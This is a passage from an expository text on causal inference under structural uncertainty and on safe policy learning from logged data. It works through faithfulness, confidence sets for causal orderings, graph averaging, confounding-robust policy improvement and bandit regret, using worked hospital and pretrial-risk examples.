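With pointwise consistency, the sample size needed can differ for every model, so nobody can tell when the sample is large enough without knowing which model is true. Uniform consistency provides one sample size that works for the whole set. A guarantee of the form "for every model in 𝓜, with probability at least 1 − δ" therefore requires uniform consistency. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, first presented in 2003, Zhang (2012) likewise prefers uniform consistency because it controls the worst-case error at a finite sample size.

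Robins and colleagues proved that the Markov and faithfulness assumptions are not enough for uniform consistency. In the training example, for any sample size, we can choose a direct effect so close to −0.3 that the data look almost exactly like data from the graph X → S ← Y. Any procedure, whether or not it tests for independence, must then give nearly the same answers, with nearly the same probabilities, in both cases. But the effect of test scores on wages is 0.5 in one case and 0 in the other, so the procedure must often be badly wrong in at least one of them. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, note that the result holds even when there are no unmeasured common causes.

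It does require some doubt about the order of the variables or hidden confounders. If the analyst knows that there are no hidden confounders and that training comes before the test and the test before the wage, she can regress wages on scores and training. The coefficient on scores will be 0.5, even if the cancellation is exact.

Stronger versions of faithfulness restore uniform guarantees. Strong faithfulness requires the relevant correlations to be at least some fixed size λ, not just nonzero. Zhang proves uniform consistency under two such assumptions for linear models with an unknown time order. With λ = 0.1, about 800 records give an 80% chance of detecting any correlation that the assumption allows. But strong faithfulness excludes much more than ordinary faithfulness. In the training example, ordinary faithfulness fails at a single value of the direct effect, while strong faithfulness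 fails at every value between −0.4 and −0.2. Strong faithfulness also excludes weak arrows, although many real effects are weak.

Spirtes and Zhang's weaker substitute, k-triangle-faithfulness, applies only to groups of three variables that are all directly connected to one another. Roughly, it requires the correlation between two of them to be at least k times as strong as their direct connection, which allows weak direct connections but rules out near-cancellations. The data cannot confirm either assumption, because they cannot distinguish a correlation of 0.001 from zero.

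Other methods infer directions from the shape or size of the noise. One of the best known, LiNGAM (2006), assumes linear effects and noise that isn't normally distributed. If training affects wages, the part of wages that training doesn't predict is independent of training. If the analyst instead predicts training from wages, the leftover part is uncorrelated with wages but not independent of them, which shows that the direction is wrong. With such noise, LiNGAM can tell the three equivalent graphs in the table apart. Ni cautions that noise close to normal gives little information about direction in a finite sample, so near-failures of the assumption are a problem here too.

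Another assumption is that every variable has noise of the same variance σ². If X affects Y with strength b, the variance of X is σ² and that of Y is (1 + b²)σ², so the variable that varies less is the cause. This method works even with normal noise, but it depends on units. Recording wages in cents instead of dollars multiplies their variance by 10,000 and can reverse the inferred direction of cause.

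### The worst effect over all the graphs

One way to decide is to calculate the effect under every remaining graph and plan for the worst case. Padh and colleagues cite Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009) for bounds on effects over a Markov equivalence class. In the training example, the analyst adjusts for the direct causes of training in each graph. Training has none in the first graph, so she regresses wages on training alone and gets 0.3. Test scores are a direct cause of training in the other two, so she includes them and gets 0. The effect is therefore either 0 or 0.3.

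Suppose the training costs the equivalent of 0.1 in wages. The worst-case net benefit is −0.1, so a maximin planner doesn't fund it. A minimax-regret planner who can offer the course to a randomly chosen share δ of workers falls short of the best choice by 0.2(1 − δ) if the course works and by 0.1δ if it doesn't. The larger shortfall is smallest when the two are equal, at δ = 2/3, so she offers the course to two-thirds of the workers.

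Padh and colleagues extend the approach to sets of graphs based on imperfect expert knowledge. The user lists the arrows that are certainly present and those that are certainly absent, and leaves the others open. In their four-variable example, the experts are sure of three arrows and exclude two, which leaves five possible graphs. The method searches for the smallest and largest effect over all the allowed graphs. Larger problems have too many graphs to check one by one, so the method uses gradient-based optimisation, which can miss the true extremes. It also assumes that every common cause is in the data.

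These ranges can be more useful than ranges from the records alone, because each graph gives a single number when no variables are hidden. But if even one allowed graph has no path from the action to the outcome, the range includes zero. If experts cannot rule out such a graph, a maximin decision-maker will reject any action that costs something, however strongly the action and outcome are correlated.

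### Why learning a graph first makes intervals too narrow

With a finite sample, the estimated effect under each graph is also uncertain. A common approach is to learn one graph from the data and then compute a confidence interval for the effect as if that graph were certain. Strieder, Freidling and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence in Causal Discovery with Linear Causal Models*, show that this can fail badly even with two variables. They assume linear effects and equal noise variances, so the data do identify the causal direction.

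Suppose X affects Y with a strength of 0.05, so the variance of Y is only 0.25% larger than that of X. Even with 1,000 records, X has the larger variance in about 48% of samples by chance. In those samples the analyst concludes that Y causes X and that X therefore has no effect on Y. Her 95% confidence interval is then the single number 0, which excludes the true effect. Raising the confidence level to 99% wouldn't help, because the interval leaves out the uncertainty about which variable causes the other.

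The bootstrap works poorly here. It draws many new samples from the data, repeats the whole analysis on each, and takes the spread of the answers as the uncertainty. But the estimated effect jumps between zero and the regression slope whenever the two variances switch order, and the bootstrap can fail for estimates that jump.

Strieder and colleagues instead test, for every possible effect size, whether any model with that effect is compatible with the data. The confidence set contains every value they cannot reject. *Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models* (Strieder and Drton, 2023) extends the method to more variables. The table gives the share of simulated datasets in which a nominal 95% set contained the true, nonzero effect. The six-variable rows are for graphs with relatively few arrows, and "strength" in those rows means the average strength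 of an arrow.

| Variables | Strength | Records | Bootstrap with graph search | Testing every effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 100 | 56% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 67% | 96% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 96% | 98% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 100 | 70% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 76% | 98% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 95% | 100% |

The bootstrap works well when effects are strong enough to reveal the causal direction and fails when they are weak. In the two-variable case, its errors are small in absolute terms, since the analyst reports an effect of 0 when the true effect is 0.05. These errors still matter for safety if the true effect is a slight harm to a very large number of people.

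Near-cancellation under faithfulness alone is worse because the two candidate effects were 0 and 0.5. Suppose a method's confidence sets contain the true effect in at least 95% of samples under either model. The samples look almost the same under both models, so at least about 90% of the sets must contain both 0 and 0.5. A method can guarantee this coverage, but it can't also guarantee short sets. Strieder and Drton avoid this problem only by assuming equal variances. Their simulations suggest that small departures from that assumption do little damage, but when the variances are free to differ, the data generally don't identify the effect.

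Most of these guarantees are asymptotic, meaning coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows. One variant uses part of the data to pick a candidate model and the rest to test against it. This variant is valid at any sample size, but its sets are wider.

Computation is another limit, because twelve variables can form more than 10²⁶ graphs. Strieder and Drton reduce the work by searching over causal orderings instead, which list the variables so that none affects an earlier one. Twelve variables still have 479 million orderings, though the data exclude most of them early in the search.

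*Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (Wang, Kolar and Drton, 2023) constructs a confidence set of causal orderings for models in which the effects are nonlinear or the noise isn't normal. The method tests each ordering by predicting each variable from the earlier ones and checking whether the prediction errors are independent of those earlier variables, and it keeps every ordering that passes. If the effects are linear and the noise is normal, the tests have no power to reject wrong orderings, so the set is still valid but almost uninformative.

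Their example uses daily stock returns for twelve industries. A standard algorithm gives one ordering, with utilities first and manufacturing before chemicals. An analyst who trusted it would conclude that chemicals have no effect on manufacturing. The 95% confidence set contains roughly 10,600 orderings, about one in 45,000 of those possible. All of them put utilities first, but many differ from the algorithm's ordering elsewhere. The 90% confidence set for the effect of chemicals on manufacturing has three separate parts, none of which an average would describe well: exactly 0, 0.268 to 0.413, and 0.980 to 1.093.

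Sometimes no ordering passes, and the resulting set is empty. Wang, Kolar and Drton regard an empty set as a useful warning that the assumed type of model is wrong. When Strieder and colleagues analysed five real datasets, one of the methods that did best in their simulations produced an empty set every time. Another of their methods gave sensible results on the same data, but it can never produce an empty set, so users would not get this warning.

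### Averaging over graphs

Worst-case rules and confidence sets treat every remaining graph alike. Someone who thinks one graph is much more plausible than another may want to use that judgement. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that a person whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as if she had a probability for every event and maximised expected utility. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, prove a causal version. They add the condition that choosing an action means intervening on a variable in the true causal model. A consistent person then chooses the action a that maximises

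Σ_G P(G) · E_G[ u | do(a) ]

P(G) is her probability for causal model G, and E_G[u | do(a)] is the expected utility of taking action a if G is true. The theorem covers problems with finitely many actions and a best and a worst consequence.

In the training example, suppose the planner gives the first graph a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.25. The expected effect is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is more than the cost of 0.1, so she funds the course. If she gives each graph a probability of one-third, the expected effect is exactly 0.1 and she is indifferent. The theorem doesn't require the probabilities to be accurate, so a planner who is certain of the wrong graph can satisfy all its conditions and lose money on every course she funds.

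Kaptein gives three conditions under which averaging leads to a different decision from picking the more probable graph. There has to be real doubt about the graph, the graphs have to recommend clearly different actions, and the loss has to depend strongly on the action taken. The decision whether to fund a training course shows how these conditions interact. Let p be the probability that training affects wages, with an effect of 0.3 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A planner who picks the more probable graph funds the course when p is above 0.5. A planner who averages funds it when 0.3p exceeds the cost. If the cost is 0.1, the threshold is p = 1/3, so the two planners disagree only when p is between 1/3 and 1/2. If the cost is 0.2, they disagree when p is between 1/2 and 2/3.

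Kaptein also states a lower bound on the benefit of averaging, which is positive whenever there is any doubt about the graph, the best actions differ and the loss is sensitive to the action. This bound cannot be right in general, because at p = 0.6 and a cost of 0.1 these conditions hold, but both planners fund the course and averaging has no benefit.

In Kaptein's 6,400 simulation runs, averaging reduced the mean loss by 0.103 compared with picking one graph, and it helped most in small samples. The setting was favourable because each direction was equally likely and the data had curved relationships or uneven noise, which the search methods rely on to find the direction. Kaptein approximated the probability of each direction by counting how often the search returned it in 100 bootstrap samples. Kaptein adds that no existing method estimates these probabilities well when the action is a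 yes-or-no treatment, which is the most common kind of decision in this literature.

One of Kaptein's two optimality theorems is labelled "frequentist", but it guarantees only the lowest average loss when the true graph is drawn from the analyst's prior. The label usually suggests a guarantee that holds whichever model is true.

Kaptein gives an example in which two graphs imply opposite effects, so the average of their recommended actions is close to zero and fails under both. Kaptein's definition would avoid this by averaging the losses and then picking the best action. The two procedures agree for the quadratic loss in the simulations but not in general, so a planner should average the losses.

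### Acting only if all the graphs agree

A set of graphs and a bound for each graph can be combined into a guarantee that needs no prior. Let G* be the true graph and τ the true average effect of the action. The method has two parts:

- a set 𝒢̂ of graphs, computed from the data, that leaves out G* with probability at most 0.025;
- for each graph G, a lower bound L_G on the effect, computed as if G were true, such that the bound for the true graph exceeds τ with probability at most 0.025.

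The rule is to act only if 𝒢̂ is not empty and every L_G in it is above zero.

Suppose the rule recommends the action although τ is zero or negative. If 𝒢̂ contains the true graph, then L_G* is above zero and therefore above τ, so that bound has failed. If not, the set has failed. A harmful action thus requires at least one of the two failures, and the probability that at least one occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities:

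P( act and τ ≤ 0 ) ≤ P( G* is not in 𝒢̂ ) + P( L_G* > τ ) ≤ 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05

The two failures don't have to be independent, so the analyst can use the same data for both parts. But she must calculate each bound's failure probability over all possible samples, not only those in which that bound's graph is in the set.

The number of graphs doesn't appear in the formula because only the true graph's bound has to be right. Any graph's bound can block an action, so a correct bound for the true graph is enough to block a harmful one. Even if the other bounds are completely wrong, they can at worst block a good action. If every bound had to be right, the analyst would have to allow for errors in all of them, and with millions of orderings the bounds would become very wide.

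Strieder and Drton (2024), in *Dual Likelihood for Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty*, rely on the same argument. Their confidence region combines one interval for each graph that allows an effect, plus zero if the data cannot exclude it. The proof needs only the test for the true graph to be valid, and the test threshold depends on the number of variables, not the number of graphs. More graphs still slow the computation and make it less likely that all the bounds will be positive.

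The two-step approach fails because its set contains a single graph. In the two-variable example, that graph was wrong in 48% of samples, far above the 2.5% that the rule allows. A search that relies only on faithfulness and reports one equivalence class has the same problem, since near-cancellation can make it miss the true graph about 95% of the time. A confidence set for orderings, such as Wang, Kolar and Drton's, could supply the first part. A graph may have several valid orderings, but the set needs to contain at least one that the analyst could have named in advance. Because that set's coverage is asymptotic, the 0.05 bound would then hold only in the large-sample limit.

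The condition that the set is not empty matters in practice. If no graph fits the data, "every bound is positive" is trivially true, and a program that doesn't check for this would act even though its model had failed.

The rule is so cautious that it would never fund the course in the three-variable training example, because two of the three equivalent graphs give an effect of zero. Adding schooling to the survey could change that by ruling out those two graphs. So could an experiment that raises some workers' training at random and measures whether their wages change. If a graph contains a hidden confounder, the analyst can use one of the earlier partial-identification bounds as L_G, and the proof stays the same.

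The 0.05 is the probability that the rule recommends a given proposed action and the action does not help, not the share of recommended actions that are harmful. Suppose an agency applies the rule to 1,000 proposed programmes, of which 900 would do harm and 100 would help. If the rule approves 5% of the harmful programmes and 60% of the helpful ones, the agency runs 45 harmful programmes and 60 helpful ones. The guarantee holds, yet 43% of the programmes it runs do harm. If 100 of the proposals were harmful and 900 helpful, the same approval rates would give 5 harmful programmes and 540 helpful ones, so less than 1% would do harm. An agency that wants to limit this share also needs to know what proportion of the proposals it receives are harmful and how often the rule approves helpful ones.

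## Learning from logged data a policy no worse than the present one (from 2015)

An organisation that already follows a policy has records of each case's traits, the action taken and the outcome, which computer scientists call logged data. From 2015, several groups of researchers tried to learn better policies from such data and to prove, before anyone used a new policy, that it would do at least as well on average as the present one. Because the new policy is untested, the proof must rely on some knowledge of how people or programs chose the logged actions.

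### Switching only when a lower bound beats the baseline

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposes replacing the present policy with a new one only if a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value exceeds the present policy's value.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier sections had flipped a coin for each patient, and now considers treating everyone. Each patient had a 0.5 chance of treatment, so each treated patient stands for two patients, herself and one who missed out by chance. The estimate is therefore

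V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[Xᵢ = 1] · Yᵢ / 0.5

where 1[Xᵢ = 1] is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. If 70% of the treated half recovered, the estimate is 0.70. Each term in the sum lies between 0 and 2, so a standard inequality puts the 95% lower bound at 0.70 − 2.45/√n. With 400 records the bound is 0.58. This is below the present recovery rate of 0.60 (which we take as known), so the hospital changes nothing. With 1,000 records the bound is 0.62, and it switches.

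The hospital must not use the same records both to pick a candidate and to test it. If it tried twenty policies that were no better than the present one, and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64% if the tests were independent. The usual remedy is to choose the candidate on one part of the data and compute its bound on the rest. Long sequences of decisions can also make the bound very loose. If a coin flip decided each of ten steps, only about one record in 1,024 would match a fixed new plan, and that record would count 1,024 times.

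This guarantee bounds the average outcome, holds with probability 0.95 and needs neither a causal graph nor a model of the outcome. But the analyst must know how probable each logged action was. A program that randomises its recommendations can store those probabilities, but doctors don't choose treatments at random. The analyst can instead estimate the probability of treatment from the share treated among patients with the same recorded traits. If the doctors also responded to something unrecorded, such as frailty, that estimate is wrong for individual patients. More records would then only make the hospital more confident in 0.70, although the true rate could be as low as 0.35, the lower end of the no-assumption bounds.

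### A limit on the hidden confounding

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, replace the known probabilities with a limit on how wrong the recorded shares can be. They use the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Let p be the share treated among patients with the same recorded traits. Let e be the true chance of treatment for those who also share the same outcome under treatment, which the doctors may have partly foreseen. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the model assumes that

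1/Γ ≤ [e/(1 − e)] / [p/(1 − p)] ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. When p is 0.5, Γ = 2 means the true chance lies between one-third and two-thirds. With no limit on Γ, the model gives the no-assumption bounds again.

To apply the model to the hospital, let w₁ be the weight 1/e for treated patients who recovered and w₀ the weight for treated patients who didn't. With p = 0.5, both weights must lie between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ. Treated patients who recovered make up 35% of all patients, and treated patients who didn't make up 15%. Correct weights scale these two groups up to the whole population, so

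recovery if everyone is treated = 0.35w₁, with 0.35w₁ + 0.15w₀ = 1

Since w₀ is at most 1 + Γ, the recovery rate is at least 1 − 0.15(1 + Γ) = 0.85 − 0.15Γ. Since w₁ is at least 1 + 1/Γ, the rate is also at least 0.35(1 + 1/Γ). The sharp worst case, meaning the lowest rate that the data and the model allow, is the larger of these two bounds. It is at least the present rate of 0.60 only when Γ is at most 5/3.

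At 5/3, the worst case is that the doctors treated 58% of the patients who would recover with treatment and 37.5% of those who wouldn't. Half of the untreated patients would then recover with treatment, the same share that recovered without it. Treating everyone changes care only for the half who now go untreated, so it improves on present practice only if the treatment helps them. The limit of 5/3 is therefore the amount of favourable selection at which the treatment would, on average, make no difference to those patients.

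### Choosing the best worst-case improvement

Kallus and Zhou search over a whole class of policies that depend on recorded traits, such as decision trees of limited depth. With higher outcomes counted as better, their objective is

max_π min_W [ V̂(π; W) − V̂(π₀; W) ]

where W is any set of weights that the chosen Γ allows and π₀ is the baseline. The baseline must be a fixed rule, such as treating nobody or following a written guideline. For each candidate policy, a program sorts the patients by how much they contribute to the comparison and finds the cut-off at which the weights should switch from their lowest to their highest values. It then adjusts the policy and repeats. If π₀ is one of the candidates, the best worst-case improvement is at least zero, because π₀ improves on itself by exactly zero.

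Their estimate divides the weights in each treatment group by the group's total. The weights can have the wrong total before this division, so the uncertainty set is larger than the marginal sensitivity model requires. If the hospital treats everyone, the worst case becomes 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3Γ), which falls below 0.60 once Γ exceeds about 1.56.

| Γ | True chance of treatment | Sharp worst case | Worst case with rescaled weights |
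|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 5/3 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| no limit | 0 to 1 | 0.35 | 0 |

When Γ is large, the rescaled bound is worse than the bound of 0.35 that follows from the records without any model of the confounding. More recent estimators restore the missing constraint and reach the sharp bound.

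Some of them are also doubly robust, meaning they combine a model of who gets treated with a model of the outcomes. In Kallus and Zhou's method, an error in the estimated share p adds directly to the error in the policy's value. They left it to later research to find a method in which two errors multiply instead. If each model is off by about 10%, the product is about 1%. These improvements make better use of the data for a given Γ, but they can't show whether the hospital's Γ is right.

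Kallus and Zhou's guarantee concerns the learned policy's average improvement over π₀. It covers every model in which the true weights lie within the limits set by Γ. For two treatments and δ no larger than 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π̂) − V(π₀) ≥ estimated worst-case improvement − [(BK + 3)/ν] · √(2 ln(20/δ)/n)

Here B is the largest possible size of an outcome, ν is the smallest true chance of any treatment, and K depends on how varied the candidate policies are. The last term shrinks as n grows, for any strength of confounding within the limit. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the policy does no harm "up to vanishing terms".

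Those terms can be large. For the hospital at Γ = 5/3, ν is 0.375. Even if K were zero, the last term at 95% confidence would exceed five percentage points until the hospital had about 307,000 records. The theorem proves that the method works in the long run and gives how fast the error falls. To certify a policy from a few thousand records, the hospital would do better to compute a worst-case confidence bound for that policy on records it had held back, as in the 2015 approach.

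Kallus and Zhou also offer a less cautious version, which limits the average distance between the true and recorded weights as well as each individual distance. It suits cases where the doctors had private information about only a few exceptional patients. The guarantee then depends on two limits that nobody can check from the records.

### The hormone therapy test

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on a well-known failure of observational research. In the Women's Health Initiative, an observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel clinical trial, the researchers had to stop the treatment arm early because heart disease had increased dangerously. A common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise more and eat better.

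Kallus and Zhou learned policies from data on 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated those policies on data from 13,594 women in the randomised trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure minus a bonus for treatment, which represented benefits such as relief from menopause symptoms. They invented the bonus and varied it to see how the method behaved when treatment was bad for nearly everyone, good for nearly everyone, or good for some.

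When treatment was bad for nearly everyone, the robust policies treated almost nobody, while policies that ignored hidden confounding did harm. At intermediate bonuses, some values of Γ gave policies that improved on treating nobody, while the standard methods still did harm. When treatment was good for nearly everyone, the robust policies treated too few women and did worse than the standard ones. The trial is a strong test because its randomisation doesn't depend on Γ, but the bonus was invented, so the results are not evidence about whom doctors should treat.

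### Where a value of Γ could come from

The analyst can't estimate Γ from the records, because they don't include how the untreated patients would have done with treatment. But the analyst can gauge how much a hidden trait might matter by leaving out each recorded trait in turn and checking how much the predicted odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, leaving out a single trait usually changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, but leaving out age changed them more. Kallus and Zhou therefore suggest protecting against confounding within about that range if no unrecorded trait is likely to matter as much as age.

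They then plot how each learned policy would do if the true limit were larger or smaller than the one used to train it. A policy trained with Γ = 1.05 could do substantial harm at true limits of 1.1 to 1.2. One trained with Γ = 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2 and lost little if the confounding was weaker. The plot shows how choosing the wrong Γ would affect the results, but it gives no evidence about which value is right.

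A weakness of the comparison with recorded traits is that researchers may have failed to record an important trait because it is hard to measure. The combined effect of several minor unrecorded traits can also exceed the hospital's limit of 5/3. If three such traits each multiply the odds of treatment by 1.2, together they can multiply them by 1.73.

It is often more honest to report the break-even value of Γ and let people who know the hospital judge it. The doctors would then consider whether they could have foreseen outcomes well enough to treat 58% of the patients who would benefit from treatment or recover without it, but only 37.5% of the rest. An analyst who instead lowers Γ until a favoured policy passes has no guarantee.

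A trial can show that a proposed Γ is too small. If the hospital treated a random sample of patients and 50% recovered, Γ would have to be at least 7/3, ignoring sampling error, because the sharp worst case is above 50% for any smaller value. A 70% recovery rate would not prove that Γ is 1, because hidden differences can cancel out in the average.

### Adding trials that recorded less

Joshi and colleagues avoid Γ by combining the records with randomised trials. They consider a policy that depends on two sets of traits, when each available trial recorded only one of them. Their objective is

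max_π { min_M E_π[Y; M] − E[Y] }

where M ranges over all models that fit both the records and the trials. The second term is the present average outcome, which the records reveal. Unlike Kallus and Zhou's baseline, this one can be the doctors' own unrecorded judgement.

The numerical example has two yes-or-no traits, which we can take to be age and blood pressure. Ten per cent of patients are older, ten per cent have high blood pressure, and the two traits are independent. So 81% of patients are younger with normal pressure, and all of them would recover without the drug. Half of each group takes the drug, so the records show that 40.5% of all patients are younger, have normal pressure, went without the drug and recovered. Without further data, 40.5% is the best lower bound on the true figure of 81%.

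We also have a trial that recorded age but not blood pressure. It shows that 81% of all patients are younger and would recover without the drug. Some of these might have high pressure. According to the records, 9% of all patients are younger with high pressure. Half of that group went without the drug and none of them recovered, so at most the other half, 4.5% of all patients, could be among the 81%. At least 0.81 − 0.045 = 0.765 of all patients must then be younger, have normal pressure and be people who would recover without the drug.

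A second trial, which recorded only blood pressure, shows that 1% of all patients have high pressure and would recover without the drug. The records show that at least half of this group is older, so its younger members make up at most 0.5% of all patients. The bound therefore rises to 0.81 − 0.005 = 0.805.

These numbers are for one group under one action. The last column gives the guaranteed recovery rate, found by applying the same bounds to all four groups and adding up the best action's bound for each. Under present practice, 50% of patients recover.

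| Data | Younger, normal pressure, no drug | Guaranteed recovery under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.405 | 0.50 |
| Records and the age trial | 0.765 | 0.90 |
| Records and both trials | 0.805 | 0.98 |
| True value | 0.81 | 1.00 |

With the records alone, the hospital can prove only that a policy is no worse than present practice, never that it is better. With the age trial, it can prove a gain of 40 percentage points, and with both trials, 48. In this example, which patients were treated was in fact unrelated to their prospects, so a naive analysis of the records would also have found the best policy. The trials let the hospital prove that the policy is safe without assuming that treatment and prospects were unrelated.

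Joshi and colleagues prove that no better bound exists for a single group without more assumptions. For a whole policy, adding the separate bounds can give a weaker guarantee than the data support, because the worst cases may not be possible together. For example, the age trial shows that 81% of patients are younger and would recover without the drug, but the separate bounds for younger patients with normal and high pressure add up to only 76.5%. A policy that uses age alone could rely on the trial's figure and guarantee 90% without the new bounds.

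The guarantee that the learned policy at least matches the baseline also needs a condition. The printed algorithm returns the policy with the highest worst case but doesn't check whether that worst case exceeds E[Y]. The doctors' own policy may not be among the candidates, because it may use information that no candidate has. To be safe, the hospital would have to keep the doctors' policy whenever the largest worst-case difference from E[Y] was negative.

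The guarantee has no stated probability because Joshi and colleagues treat the estimated bounds as exact, and they acknowledge that they haven't dealt with the statistical problems of estimating them. With a finite sample, the largest of four noisy lower bounds tends to be too high by chance. The trials must also cover the same population as the records, but real trials often exclude the frailest patients.

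For a clinical test, Joshi and colleagues used the International Stroke Trial, which studied aspirin after a stroke, and took survival at six months as the outcome. They kept a biased selection of its patients as the "observational" data, hid each patient's state of consciousness, and held back 30% of the data for testing. The learned policies had better average outcomes than the policy reflected in the selected data, but adding the trial bounds made little difference. They note that aspirin's effect was small and confined to a narrow range of blood pressure.

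According to their appendix, the selection depended on age, sex, blood pressure and consciousness but not on who got aspirin. This changes the mix of patients but leaves the random assignment intact. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can learn a reasonable policy from real patients, but not how the method performs under hidden confounding.

### Improving a fixed rule

Government agencies often follow a written rule that gives everyone with the same traits the same action. The analyst then knows exactly how each action was chosen, so hidden confounding is not a concern. But weights that divide by the probability of an action are undefined when the rule never takes that action. If a rule never treats people under 65, a 60-year-old's probability of treatment is zero, and the data contain no outcomes for treated 60-year-olds.

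Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, fill the gap with assumptions about how outcomes vary between similar people. Suppose 70% of 65-year-olds recover with treatment, and 62% of people at every younger age recover without it. If the recovery rate under treatment changes by at most one percentage point per year of age, then at least 65% of 60-year-olds would recover with treatment. The hospital can safely lower the minimum age for treatment to 57, where the worst case is 62%. If the rate could change by up to two points per year, the hospital could safely lower the minimum age only to 61.

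The general method keeps every outcome model that satisfies the assumption and matches the observed averages. It then picks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the existing rule. In an earlier draft, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with an action that helps everyone but that the existing rule gives only to people at level 10 or above on some scale. The safe policy extends the action down to level 4 and improves the average outcome by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for giving the action to everyone. The example uses the true limit on how fast outcomes change, which an analyst wouldn't know.

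Their second example has two risk factors, and the existing rule flags only people who have both. Without further assumptions, no other rule can safely replace it. Suppose the effects of the two factors add up, and the rates of good outcomes among unflagged people are 95% with neither factor, 90% with only the first and 88% with only the second. People with both factors would then have a rate of 90 + 88 − 95 = 83% if they weren't flagged. If their rate when flagged is only 80%, the agency can safely drop the flag. It can't safely extend the flag to anyone else, because everyone it has flagged had both factors.

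Two theorems in the draft assume unlimited data. If the true outcome model satisfies the assumptions and the existing rule is among the candidates, the learned policy is at least as good on average as the existing rule. The disagreement among the remaining models limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best candidate. With finite data, the published method limits the probability of choosing a policy worse than the existing one. These guarantees depend on extrapolating correctly to combinations of people and actions that nobody has observed.

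### Pre-trial risk scores in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, which judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, consult when deciding whether to release people awaiting trial. It scores the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The violence score is a yes-or-no flag, triggered by four or more points. A current violent offence counts for two points, or three if the person is 20 or younger, and a pending charge and earlier convictions add more.

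The data come from an experiment with 1,891 first-arrest cases. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the assessment, and the judge saw it in 948 cases. They didn't randomise the scores, so two people with the same risk factors always got the same flag. With data from the cases in which the judge didn't see the assessment, the extrapolation needs weaker assumptions.

The method showed that, under several ways of weighing the outcomes, the county could safely flag fewer people as likely to commit a new violent crime. When avoiding violent crime was the main concern, the method kept the existing rule. The analysis yielded little about the other scores or the overall recommendation, because the structure of those rules left too much unidentified and some combinations of risk factors were rare. The whole dataset also contained only 109 cases of new violent crime.

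In this application, a "safe" policy is one that does no worse than the present policy on a weighted total that includes a penalty for flagging people. Such a policy can still lead to more violent crime. If the agency values an avoided violent crime at 10 and penalizes each flag by 1, a policy that removes 100 flags but leads to nine more violent crimes gains 100 units and loses 90, so it counts as an improvement. Some weighting is unavoidable, since the law requires judges to balance the risks against the burdens of detention.

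### Whether the answer is usually to change nothing

These methods may seem to mostly return the baseline. With records alone, they can't prove an improvement on the doctors. Kallus and Zhou's policies treated almost nobody in part of their range, and the Wisconsin analysis supported changing only one component. A hospital that accepts Γ = 2 also can't justify treating everyone, because the worst case is 0.55.

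How often this happens depends partly on the options, because a policy that changes only what the evidence supports is easier to prove safe. Suppose the hospital's patients form two equally large groups, and half of each group gets treatment. In the first group, 80% recover with treatment and 30% without. In the second, 60% recover with treatment and 70% without. The overall rates are the same as before. The hospital could treat everyone in the first group and let the doctors keep deciding for the second. In the first group, the present recovery rate is 0.55 and the sharp worst case with treatment for everyone is 0.90 − 0.10Γ over the relevant range. This policy is therefore safe up to Γ = 3.5, compared with 5/3 when the hospital could only treat all patients or keep its present policy.

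Better data can matter even more, as the two trials in Joshi and colleagues' example show. Where neither better data nor a more selective policy is available, keeping the baseline may be right, but it can mean missing an improvement, which the guarantee doesn't measure. At Γ = 2 in the original hospital, without the two groups, treating everyone would give a recovery rate between 0.55 and 0.775. Keeping the doctors' policy, which has a recovery rate of 0.60, avoids a possible loss of up to 5 percentage points but may give up a gain of up to 17.5 points.

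A planner who minimised maximum regret would accept some of that risk. She would treat a randomly chosen 78% of patients and leave the other 22% to the doctors, which limits her regret to 3.9 points in either direction. Her policy could lower the recovery rate to 0.561, so it would fail any test that requires the new policy to be no worse than the present one.

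## Learning by intervening without knowing the graph (from 2015)

The methods above mainly use existing data. A hospital that assigns treatments itself can learn more, because hidden confounders no longer influence who gets which treatment. But whenever it tries a treatment that turns out to be worse than another, the patients who receive it are worse off. From 2015, researchers studied how much causal knowledge can reduce this harm, and then what a learner can still achieve without the causal graph.

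### Bandits and regret

The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses one of K actions and sees the outcome of that action only. Let μ(a) be the average outcome of action a, μ* the highest of these averages, and aₜ the action in round t. The cumulative regret is

R_T = T·μ* − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

If the best treatment cures 70% of patients and a learner gives 1,000 patients a treatment that cures 60%, the learner's regret is 100 recoveries. A learner that never settles on the best action has linear regret, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. If regret is sublinear, the average regret per round approaches zero.

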